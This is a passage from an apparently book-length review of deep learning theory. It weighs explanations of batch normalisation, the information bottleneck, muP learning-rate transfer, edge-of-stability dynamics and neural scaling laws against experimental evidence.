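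All these accounts imply that batch normalisation speeds up training, so the drop from 31.0 to 13.3 million steps shows that the technique works but isn't evidence for one account over another. In the worked example, a measured exponent could not separate theories A and C for the same reason. Santurkar and colleagues got similar gains from other normalisation formulas, even though these made the layers' inputs less steady than they were with no normalisation. Someone with a mistaken theory can still invent a useful technique, especially if the technique changes several things at once.

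The original explanation is nevertheless still taught. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that without batch normalisation later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target", and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also presents normalisation as a remedy for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the smoother-loss account because it is easier to test directly, but the most direct test so far contradicts much of that account.

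### The information bottleneck

The mutual information between two variables is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good layer keeps the information about the input needed to predict the label and discards the rest. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs could discard the colour of the sofa in a photo. This compression of the input is different from compressing a network's weights to obtain error bounds.

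Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked this information during training. Their inputs were 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, so identifying a pattern took 12 bits, while the pattern carried just under 1 bit of information about the label. They trained 50 small networks of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and counted which patterns led to which combinations of bins.

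The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the following thousands of passes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second period the compression phase and believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

They attributed the compression to randomness in training. After about 350 passes, the gradient's average became small compared with its variation from batch to batch. They argued that from then on the weights move almost at random among settings with low training error, and they expected this to leave each layer with as little information about the input as it can have while training error stays low.

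These experiments showed that the phases occurred and that the gradients changed at about the same time. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did not remove the randomness to see whether compression would stop, or prevent compression to see whether generalisation would suffer (question 4). They asked whether their findings would extend to larger networks (question 6), but for this they checked only the gradients, in a network trained on standard images of digits. One of their own results suggested that compression can harm generalisation. When they trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the layers lost information about the label during compression, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby blamed most of the resulting overfitting on the compression phase.

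### Other units and no randomness

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) tested three claims: that training has these two phases, that compression causes generalisation, and that randomness causes compression. It concluded that none of them holds in general.

The compression phase usually disappeared when researchers replaced the tanh units with rectifiers. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the comparison for the small network and for a network trained on handwritten digits. In both, information about the input seemed to rise throughout training in every rectifier layer, and only the final layer, which had sigmoid units, compressed. Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, did not compress either. The rectifier networks still generalised well, as *A Generalized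 Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts in a defence of the theory.

A single tanh unit shows why the activation function matters. Suppose its input is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the unit multiplies it by a weight of 0.3 before applying tanh. The outputs are about −0.54, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.54. With 30 bins, each output falls into a different bin, so the bin identifies the input and carries 2 bits. If the weight grows to 2, the outputs become about −0.999, −0.964, 0.964 and 0.999. The two negative outputs share the lowest bin and the two positive ones share the highest, so the bin identifies only the sign of the input and carries 1 bit. A rectifier doesn't flatten large positive values, so a larger weight moves them further apart. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that the weights in their networks grew considerably during training.

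Saxe and colleagues also removed the randomness from training by using all the examples at every step, and found the same compression in the tanh networks. Random wandering therefore can't be necessary for compression, which undermines the proposed mechanism even in the networks where the phases do appear.

The tanh example also shows a problem with the measurements. The exact outputs 0.964 and 0.999 are still different, so they identify the input and the unit has lost no information. In the original experiment, the exact information stays at 12 bits as long as all 4,096 patterns produce different outputs, whether or not the network generalises. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) explains that if the inputs vary continuously, the exact information in a network without added noise is infinite for all the standard activation functions. The reported fall therefore depends partly on the width of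 the bins, which the researchers chose.

That paper avoided the problem by using networks whose units can output only a limited set of values, which made an exact calculation possible. Tanh networks compressed only in the last hidden layer, and rectifier networks didn't compress in any hidden layer. Networks with many units per layer lost no information even at low precision.

### Replies and later estimates

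Defenders of the theory argued that better measurements would find the missing compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression using estimators that adapt to a network's activity. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites two other positive results. Gabrié and colleagues found that rectifier networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task. A later study found both phases in VGG16, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

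Saxe and colleagues did find that networks compress the irrelevant part of the input. But this happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input could still rise. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) fairly concludes that they refuted a universal compression phase but not every role for compression. The remaining claim is much weaker, though, since many theories would predict that a trained classifier responds less to irrelevant details.

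Other defenders changed the theory. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) found that some rectifier networks compress and others don't, and added an auxiliary function to the theory so that it could explain both. The paper presents this as support for the theory, but a theory that fits a network whether or not it compresses no longer predicts compression. Much like Ptolemy's epicycles, the added function adjusts the theory to fit what was observed. The 2025 defence replaces the original measure with one based on synergy, the extra predictive power of inputs considered together, and reports clear compression phases where the old measure had failed. The new measure may well be better, but it was introduced after the failures it repairs, so the revised theory needs to predict something new.

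Researchers still disagree about the theory. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats the two phases as established and compares their timing with other late changes in training. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) counts the inconsistent estimates against the theory, and notes that networks can generalise without clear compression and can generalise poorly despite compressing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites recent evidence that even the late layers of language models contain very rich information. An optimal bottleneck would discard any of that information the prediction didn't need.

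*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) acknowledges the earlier criticism but still uses the theory to describe the training of large language models as lossy compression. Even a clear compression phase in such models would not show that compression makes them generalise. To show that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models to the same training loss, suppressing compression in one, and compare them on new text.

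## Two derivations that made correct predictions

The information bottleneck and internal covariate shift theories proposed causes but made few numerical predictions. Two theories of the learning rate have been more exact. One predicts how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider, and the other predicts the sharpness at which gradient descent will settle. Both start from the update rule, and experiments have largely confirmed their predictions, though part of the first theory's explanation may be wrong.

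### Two infinite-width limits

The width N of a network is the number of units in each layer. Large networks have too many units to track individually, so theorists often let N go to infinity, as physicists do with the number of particles when they derive the gas laws. Simon and colleagues describe two such limits, which differ in how strongly the network scales down its output.

A network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units outputs a sum of 10,000 terms, one per unit. If its weights are random at the start and of about size 1, most of the terms cancel and the sum is only about √10,000, or 100. Training moves the weights in directions that improve the output, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If each weight moves by δ, the sum changes by about 10,000δ. The table shows what this implies if training has to change the output by about 1.

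| | Sum divided by √N (100) | Sum divided by N (10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Change in output if each weight moves by δ | about 100δ | about δ |
| Movement needed to change the output by 1 | about 0.01 | about 1 |

When the network divides by √N, each weight has to move by only 1 per cent of its size, and this figure shrinks towards zero as N grows. Theorists call this regime lazy. Because the weights θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀, a first-order approximation describes the whole of training:

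f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so the training dynamics have an exact solution for a squared-error loss. They depend on the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In the lazy limit the kernel never changes, so the network amounts to an older statistical method, regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

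When the network divides by N, each weight has to change by about its own size. The hidden units then adapt to the data, and theorists call this the rich regime.

The kernel theory is exact in its limit, and it accurately predicts the test error of networks that are close to lazy. But lazy networks can't learn features, because their hidden units respond to each input almost as they did before training. Ordinary networks do learn features, so the theory often overestimates how many examples they need. The factor of 1/√N came from the usual recipe for random starting weights, which keeps signals at a steady size before training begins. This choice of scaling decided whether the network could learn features at all, so infinite width was not a harmless idealisation (question 1).

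The scaling also matters at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss fell. When it was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three units. A switch from lazy to rich training within a single run is one proposed explanation for delayed generalisation.

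### A learning rate that transfers

Engineers usually find a good learning rate by trial and error, which is too expensive for the largest models. They would like to tune a small model and copy its settings to a larger one, but the best learning rate normally changes with the network's width. The maximal update parameterisation, or muP, is a set of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates so that every layer keeps learning features at any width. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extended the rules to Adam and tested them on large models.

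They illustrate the derivation with a very simple network, f(x) = (v · u)x, where u and v are lists of N weights. In the standard parameterisation, the weights in u start at about size 1 and those in v at about 1/√N, so v · u is about 1. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds cu to v and cv to u, where c is a number of about size 1 that depends on the error. The output becomes

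(v·u + c u·u + c v·v + c² u·v) x

The term u·u is a sum of N squares, so with N = 10,000 a single step raises the output from about 1 to about 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by N would prevent this. But each weight in u would then move by only about a millionth of its size, so the first layer would learn almost nothing.

Under muP, the weights in v start at about size 1/N, and the learning rate is 1/N for v and N for u. After one step the output is

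(v·u + c (u·u)/N + cN (v·v) + c² u·v) x

Now (u·u)/N and N(v·v) are both about 1 at any width, so both layers contribute to the change and neither makes the output explode.

A similar argument applies to the hidden layers of a deeper network trained with Adam. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the changes all push the same way, the sum computed by a unit with N inputs changes by about Nη, so η has to be proportional to 1/N. A network 16 times as wide should have a learning rate 16 times smaller in these layers. With this scaling, both training and the best value of the remaining "base" learning rate should approach limits as N grows.

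Yang and Hu's team first checked this on simple image networks. In the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under muP, the same learning rate was best at widths of 128 and 8,192.

They then tuned a language model with 13 million weights and copied the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The large model reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When they copied settings under the standard parameterisation, training diverged.

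The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and took its settings from a model with 40 million. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. However, the model with the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, so the difference in loss may not be due to the settings alone. The muP model also needed higher numerical precision to avoid diverging. Nobody knows whether the copied settings were the best ones, since finding out would require the search on the large model that the method is meant to avoid.

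Despite these reservations, muP does well on several of the six questions. Its powers of N were calculated rather than fitted (question 2), it predicted that the best base rate would stay the same (question 3), and it works for large models (question 6). The 2026 forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, by a sceptic who had partly changed his mind, calls muP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory and says some would call it the only one.

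### Right for the wrong reason?

The derivation describes networks as N goes to infinity, while engineers copy settings between two finite networks. Copying is useful only if the small network is wide enough that its best learning rate has settled but its loss has not. If the loss had settled too, there would be no reason to train the large network. Yang and colleagues admit that they can't explain why such widths exist. Simon and colleagues agree that the theory doesn't fully account for muP's success. They cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

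Another objection is that the rule doesn't need much theory. The forum post notes that a toy model is enough to rederive it, and a commenter there describes muP as just a way to keep the sizes of activations stable. This hardly counts against the rule, since a short derivation is an advantage in an explanation. But the toy argument and the much more elaborate theorems about infinite networks give the same powers of N, so successful transfer isn't evidence for one over the other (question 5).

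A more serious challenge comes from Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They looked at how much a layer's output changes, as a fraction of its size, when its weights change by a given fraction. The answer depends on alignment, the extent to which the weights, or the changes to them, point in the same direction as the layer's inputs:

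relative change in output = (alignment of update ÷ alignment of weights) × relative change in weights

Random weights are poorly aligned with the inputs, and their alignment falls as 1/√N. The derivation of muP assumes that updates stay well aligned at every width, because gradients are built from the inputs. The ratio of the updates' alignment to the weights' alignment is then proportional to √N. If a network becomes 16 times as wide, this ratio quadruples, so the relative changes in weights must be a quarter as large to compensate.

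Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio while training LLaMA-type language models. It initially depended on width, as muP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. After that, wide networks needed relative updates as large as those of narrow ones, and muP's smaller updates changed the wide networks' outputs too slowly.

The main reason seems to be batch size. When a network of width N updates on a batch of B inputs, each input's own contribution to the update is perfectly aligned with it. The other inputs' contributions are aligned with it only by chance, each to a degree of about 1/√N, but together they add up to about √(B/N) times the input's own contribution. This interference vanishes as N goes to infinity with B fixed. The LLaMA experiments, however, used about a million tokens per batch and widths of a few thousand. For a width of 2,048, √(B/N) is about 23,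 so interference dominates. Early in training, the examples in a batch tend to push the weights in similar directions, which hides the problem.

Why, then, do learning rates transfer at all? Kosson and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual form of Adam with weight decay, a step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength. Updates make the weights grow while decay makes them shrink, and once the two balance, the relative size of an update is proportional to √(ηλ). Engineers can combine this with muP in two ways:

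| Network 16 times as wide | Learning rate | Decay strength | Relative update late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | η/16 | λ | 4 times smaller |
| Independent weight decay | η/16 | 16λ | unchanged |

Standard weight decay preserves the smaller updates that muP prescribes, while independent weight decay eventually cancels them. The independent version transferred better in the LLaMA experiments and in several earlier studies, although the standard version should have done so if muP's reasoning held throughout training. Results without weight decay fell in between. In that case the weights keep growing in proportion to the learning rate, which also gradually removes the difference in relative updates.

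On this account, muP helps mainly by keeping updates small at the start of training, as engineers do when they "warm up" a learning rate from a low value. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing muP's scaling with extra warm-up (question 4). A longer linear warm-up didn't restore good transfer. An exponential warm-up from 1/16 of the usual rate often did, though it could require tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. They tested only Adam with weight decay, on language models of up to about a billion weights. Most of their findings also held for image networks trained on ImageNet, though these didn't need the extra warm-up. They treat the link between equal relative changes and equal best learning rates as a heuristic, so their account doesn't fully derive transfer either.

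A correct prediction can evidently rest on a premise that is true for only a small part of training. The calculation for the first step holds up well. Yang and colleagues measured a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, over its first few steps and found that its outputs grew with width in the standard parameterisation but not under muP. Successful transfer seemed to confirm the same reasoning for the rest of training, but direct measurements of the alignment later showed that it did not hold. An engineer who trusted the derivation throughout training would choose standard weight decay and get worse results.

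### The edge of stability

The learning rate also limits how sharp the loss can be before gradient descent becomes unstable. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½ax², where x is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so each step replaces x with (1 − ηa)x. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 multiplies the error by −0.9 at each step, so the error alternates in sign but shrinks to about half a per cent of its original size in 50 steps. A curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times larger. The threshold is 2/η, which is 20 in this example. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent is stable on a quadratic loss only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

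*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reported that the sharpness does not stay below this threshold during training. Traditional theory had suggested that staying below it is why training works. As in the batch normalisation experiment, the researchers used every training example at each step. In one run, they trained a small image network at a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness rose past 2/0.01 = 200, and the weights began to oscillate more and more widely, as the quadratic predicts. After about 215 more steps the loss jumped. The sharpness then stayed near 200 and the loss kept falling, with many small rises along the way, whereas on a quadratic the weights would have diverged.

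This happened in a range of architectures. When the researchers trained a standard image network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training would therefore have stayed below the threshold only with a learning rate under about 0.0009, which they considered unreasonably slow.

They also trained a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300. If the network or the data had imposed the ceiling of 200, changing the learning rate would not have raised it. Another test used momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step. For the most common version of momentum, the quadratic calculation gives a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η, or 380 for β = 0.9 and η = 0.01. In the runs with momentum, the sharpness rose to the threshold given by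 this formula, which has no free parameters, and levelled off there.

### How oscillation lowers sharpness

The quadratic explains why the oscillations start but not why they stop. Alex Damian and colleagues found the missing step in 2022 by including the next term of the approximation, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain. Suppose the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction u from a central point w, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient there is approximately

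∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The middle term changes sign with x and drives the weights back and forth. The last term depends on x², so it has the same sign whether x is positive or negative. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term always pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and doubling x makes the push four times as strong.

The two-weight loss (ab − 1)² from the discussion of sharpness and generalisation is an example of this. At a learning rate of 0.1 the threshold is again 20. The minimum with a = 3.2 and b = 0.3125 has a sharpness of about 20.7, so it is slightly unstable. If we start with b too high by 0.1, one step lowers a to 3.174 and makes b too low. The next step raises a only to 3.188, because the step in a is proportional to b, which is now low. Over each pair of steps, a falls slightly. Within ten steps the sharpness at the bottom of the valley is below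 20 and the swings are getting smaller.

In a neural network, the sharpness tends to rise again once the oscillations have died down, and this repeating cycle keeps the sharpness near 2/η. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that the sharpness ends up well below 2/η for many simple losses but just below it for neural networks. They constructed a function whose sharpness also ends up just below 2/η, and proved why this happens for a large region of starting points.

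The oscillations themselves are hard to follow, especially when the loss is too sharp in several directions at once. Cohen and colleagues therefore averaged over them. The displacement x averages to zero, so the back-and-forth term disappears, but x² averages to a positive number σ². The average path of the weights is then

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

On average, gradient descent thus behaves as if the loss included a penalty on sharpness. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues required the sharpness to stay at 2/η once it gets there, which only one value allows:

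σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

The more strongly training would otherwise raise the sharpness, the larger the oscillations must be to hold it down. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting curve the central flow and extended it to any number of unstable directions.

This derivation takes one premise from observation, that the sharpness stays at 2/η (question 1). The feedback argument explains that plateau, but only after it had been observed. The path of the weights and the size of the oscillations are stronger tests, because nobody fitted σ² to them (question 2).

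Cohen and colleagues compared the flow with real training in six architectures, including Transformers. The flow generally stayed close to the actual weights throughout training. The usual approximation, which ignores the oscillations, drifted away from them once the sharpness reached 2/η. In one network with three unstable directions, the flow correctly predicted the average size of the swings in each direction, even though the swings looked erratic. A rival theory, which adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, improved slightly on the usual approximation before the sharpness reached 2/η but failed afterwards (question 5).

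The flow also allows an experiment that would be impossible with the real optimiser, because its oscillations can't be separated from their effect on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues removed the sharpness penalty from the flow's equations for RMSProp (Adam without momentum). The simulated network moved into sharper regions, had to take smaller steps there, and trained more slowly.

The match is weaker at high learning rates, with rectifier units, and often with the cross-entropy loss (the −log p loss that language models use), all of which are common. The theory doesn't yet cover momentum or random batches, and computing the flow is feasible only for small networks. With random batches, the sharpness still depends strongly on the learning rate and batch size, but it doesn't settle at a fixed value. The account therefore only partly passes question 6, although researchers have observed the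 edge of stability itself in larger networks trained on all their data at once.

### Why sharpness rises, and what it does

Nobody has yet derived a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks, though Simon and colleagues cite proofs for deep linear ones. The rise is smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. It disappears in the lazy limit because the Hessian hardly changes during training, so the kernel theory can't explain it either. The central flow takes the rise as given. Cohen and colleagues expect the flow to work for any loss whose sharpness rises to the threshold, whether or not the loss belongs to a neural network.

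The consequences for what a network learns are just as unclear. According to the central flow, the learning rate sets the speed of training and, separately, confines the weights to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. This confinement changes which solution training finds, but it doesn't follow that the solution generalises better. The 2021 paper doesn't claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation, and Cohen and colleagues say that their theory leaves open how the sharpness penalty affects learning. Their derivation uses only the shape of the loss, so it applies equally to a network learning to recognise photographs and to one memorising random labels.

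## Scaling laws: many derivations of one curve

Unlike the central flow, most theories of scaling laws start from a property of the data, such as how often each word occurs, and gradient descent plays little part in them. The aim is to derive how fast a network's loss falls as it gets more data or weights. Theorists have reached the same type of curve from several very different starting points, so the curve is weak evidence for any one of them. In 2026 one group went further and used measurements of the text to calculate how steep the curve should be.

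### The empirical law

When a language model is large enough for its data, its loss on new text closely follows the formula

L(P) = E + B/P^a

where P is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model can't know which word a writer will choose next. B is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. Similar formulas, with other constants, describe how the loss falls with the number of weights, N, and with the amount of computation.

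Halving the part of the loss above E takes about ten times as much data if the exponent is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.1. Companies use such fits to divide a budget between a larger model and more text. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with Boyle's law for gases, as simple regularities found by measurement, and list predicting them among the field's open problems.

The exponent is hard to measure because E has to be estimated from the same curve. Suppose E is 1.5 and ten times as much data lowers the loss from 3.5 to 2.5. The part above E falls from 2 to 1, which gives an exponent of 0.30. Ignoring E would give 0.15. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out E changed the model-size exponent for the Pythia family of language models by a factor of nearly two.

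Published exponents for data differ widely, partly for this reason. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made the first influential estimates in 2020, using a formula with no E. In 2022 DeepMind trained the Chinchilla models to find the best balance between model size and data. Other researchers later recovered the losses and refitted them.

| Models | Type of fit | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
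| Kaplan and colleagues | no irreducible loss | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla | original fit | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla | same formula, recovered losses | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | separate fit for each model size | 0.41 on average |
| Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer Transformers | separate fit for each model size | 0.51 on average |

Three of these values describe the same models. A theorist who wants to match "the" exponent therefore has a range to choose from.

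### Where a power law could come from

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. They assumed that real inputs lie near a surface with d dimensions inside the larger space of possible inputs. A network with N weights can divide this surface into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and approximate the target by a flat piece on each. The error of a flat approximation grows with the square of the width, and a squared-error loss squares it again, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). A 20-dimensional surface gives an exponent of 0.2. Kaplan's measured exponent for model size, 0.076, would require about 53 dimensions.

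Yasaman Bahri and colleagues derived a power law for networks in the lazy regime, where a fixed kernel describes training. The kernel splits the function to be learned into components, each with an eigenvalue that determines how much data the network needs to learn it. If the eigenvalue of the i-th component falls as i^−(1+a), P examples are enough to learn roughly the first P components, and the loss from the rest falls as P^−a. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) solved a related model and found that the loss levels off if the power law in the data's spectrum ends.

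Ordinary language models learn features, however, so their kernel changes during training. According to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), theorists can't predict the scaling laws of such networks from the spectrum at the start of training and need the spectrum after training. The theory's input is then a measurement of what training produced rather than a premise about the data (question 1).

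Eric Michaud and colleagues assumed in 2023 that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+a). The network learns the most common skills first, and once it has learned n of them, the remaining loss is proportional to n^−a. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a network limited by its number of weights, N, has a loss that falls as N^−a. If training data is the limit instead, the network learns a skill only after enough examples of it. In P training tokens, the n-th skill comes up about P × n^−(1+a) times, so n grows as P^(1/(1+a)) and the loss falls as P^(−a/(1+a)).

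This account links two exponents, so it can be wrong even if both curves are power laws. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) used statistics of ordinary text to estimate a at 0.25, which predicts exponents of 0.25 for model size and 0.20 for data. Kaplan's values of 0.076 and 0.095 are much smaller, and the larger one is for data. The original Chinchilla fit had the predicted order, but Barkeshli and colleagues' refit gave 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data.

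Dębowski's own theorems need weaker assumptions. They start from Zipf's law, that a few words are very common and most are rare, and reach neural scaling through vocabulary growth and the predictability of long texts. But they give only a lower limit on the loss, and so an upper limit on the exponents. With Dębowski's estimate for text, the upper limit on the data exponent is 0.20, and most of the values in the table exceed it. Either an assumption fails for these models, or the estimate, which researchers made with a compression program, doesn't apply to the models' training data.

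In 2025 Yizhou Liu and colleagues derived a power law from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions. The directions for different features then overlap and interfere. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so a network twice as wide has half as much interference. The resulting loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of distributions of feature frequencies, including ones that don't follow a power law.

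Barkeshli and colleagues showed by experiment that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next point. Neither the points nor the moves had power-law frequencies, yet the loss followed power laws with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. Nobody has derived these numbers. Predicting from counts of the moves in the training data would give an exponent of 1 for data, so the Transformer improved more slowly with data than a table of counts would.

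### What would tell the accounts apart

All these accounts lead to a power law, but they differ in what should change the exponent and in what else should happen.

| Account | What sets the exponent | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Dimension of the data | Simpler data give a steeper curve for any suitable architecture |
| Kernel spectrum | Decay of the eigenvalues | The loss levels off where the spectrum's power law ends |
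| Separate skills | Decay of the skill frequencies | The exponents for data and model size are linked, and single skills appear abruptly |
| Superposition | Geometry of overlapping directions | The loss falls as 1/width for many kinds of data |

Even accounts that share a premise can disagree. Like Liu's group, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, assume that width is the limiting factor and that tokens have random directions. In their model the steepness of the curve depends on the Zipf exponent of the words, whereas Liu's group expects word frequencies to make little difference. Enoch and Dohmatob report a close match to two collections of English text.

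Barkeshli and colleagues came closest to an intervention on the data (question 4). They trained small Transformers on increasingly realistic text, generated first by a program that chose each token using only the previous one, then by one-layer and two-layer Transformers, and finally taken from the web. The exponent for model size fell from 0.98 to 0.55 and then to about 0.50, where it stayed for web text. The exponent for data remained close to 0.5 throughout. Theories with fixed exponents have to explain why the model-size exponent halved. The steady data exponent also needs explaining if a theory derives both exponents from the data.

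The training recipe may also affect the exponent. On real text, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 with the standard parameterisation and 0.5 with muP, the scaling rules discussed above. If muP caused the difference, the exponent can't be a property of the data alone. But the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### From the statistics of text to an exponent

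In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) try to predict the exponent for data from two measurements, before seeing the learning curve. They assume that more data helps a model mainly by letting it use words further back in the text.

The first is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. For each pair of tokens, such as "Paris" and "France", Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how much more often than chance the second appears n tokens after the first. They then took the largest singular value of the resulting matrix, which measures its strongest pattern. This value falls roughly as n^−β.

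A training set of P tokens gives only an estimate of these frequencies, with a sampling error proportional to 1/√P. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a model can't benefit from tokens n places back until the strongest correlation at that distance stands out from the error. The two are equal when n^−β = P^(−1/2), up to a constant, so the usable context grows as

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is how much each extra token of context helps. Let Hₙ be the conditional entropy of the next token, meaning the average loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. As n grows, Hₙ approaches a limit H∞, and the difference falls as n^−γ. A model that makes full use of n* tokens therefore has an excess loss of about (n*)^−γ, and substituting the expression for n* gives

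L(P) − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The observed ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals from the first five points of each learning curve.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
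| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed exponent | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times longer, which should lower the excess loss by about 35 per cent. For WikiText the same calculation gives 28 per cent.

Most of the models Cagnetta and colleagues trained were GPT-2-style Transformers, with about 98 million weights for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. They trained a separate model from scratch for each amount of data and tuned its settings. They also trained LLaMA-style models, a more recent design, on TinyStories.

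A second test used the loss at each context length n. With 50 tokens of context, the loss starts to improve later and ends lower than with 5, and the theory predicts both differences. If we divide the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiply the loss by n^γ, the curves for all n should coincide. For the GPT-2-style models they coincided closely, and the match got visibly worse when β moved outside its measured range. This is a stronger test than matching the exponent alone, because dozens of curves have to agree.

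The LLaMA-style models agreed less well. Their curves came together best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With β at 0.65, the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but their overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The measurements also help answer question 5. In Michaud's model of separate skills, if the entropy falls as n^−γ, the loss should fall as P^−γ. The predicted exponents are 0.325 and 0.265, nearly twice those observed in the trained models.

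### How free of free parameters?

Cagnetta and colleagues write that their theory has no free parameters. They didn't fit γ or β to the curve of loss against data, so the theory does well on question 2. But measuring γ and β still involved choices, and one of the measurements relied on trained networks.

Nobody can measure Hₙ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from how their own models' loss fell with context length, using the largest training set. The model used to estimate γ for TinyStories therefore also provides a point on the learning curve that γ helps to predict. The prediction isn't circular, because loss could vary with context length in one way and with the amount of data in another. They also got consistent values from other types of model, including one that looks up matching passages in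 the text and has no neural network. But nobody could yet make the prediction from the text alone, without trained models.

The range of each fit was also a choice. For WikiText, the central value of γ comes from the only three points where the losses had clearly settled. Correlations in WikiText fall in two stages, and β describes the first, up to a distance of about 32 tokens. There are reasons for both choices, but the error on β is so large that any observed exponent from about 0.12 to 0.17 would have agreed with the theory.

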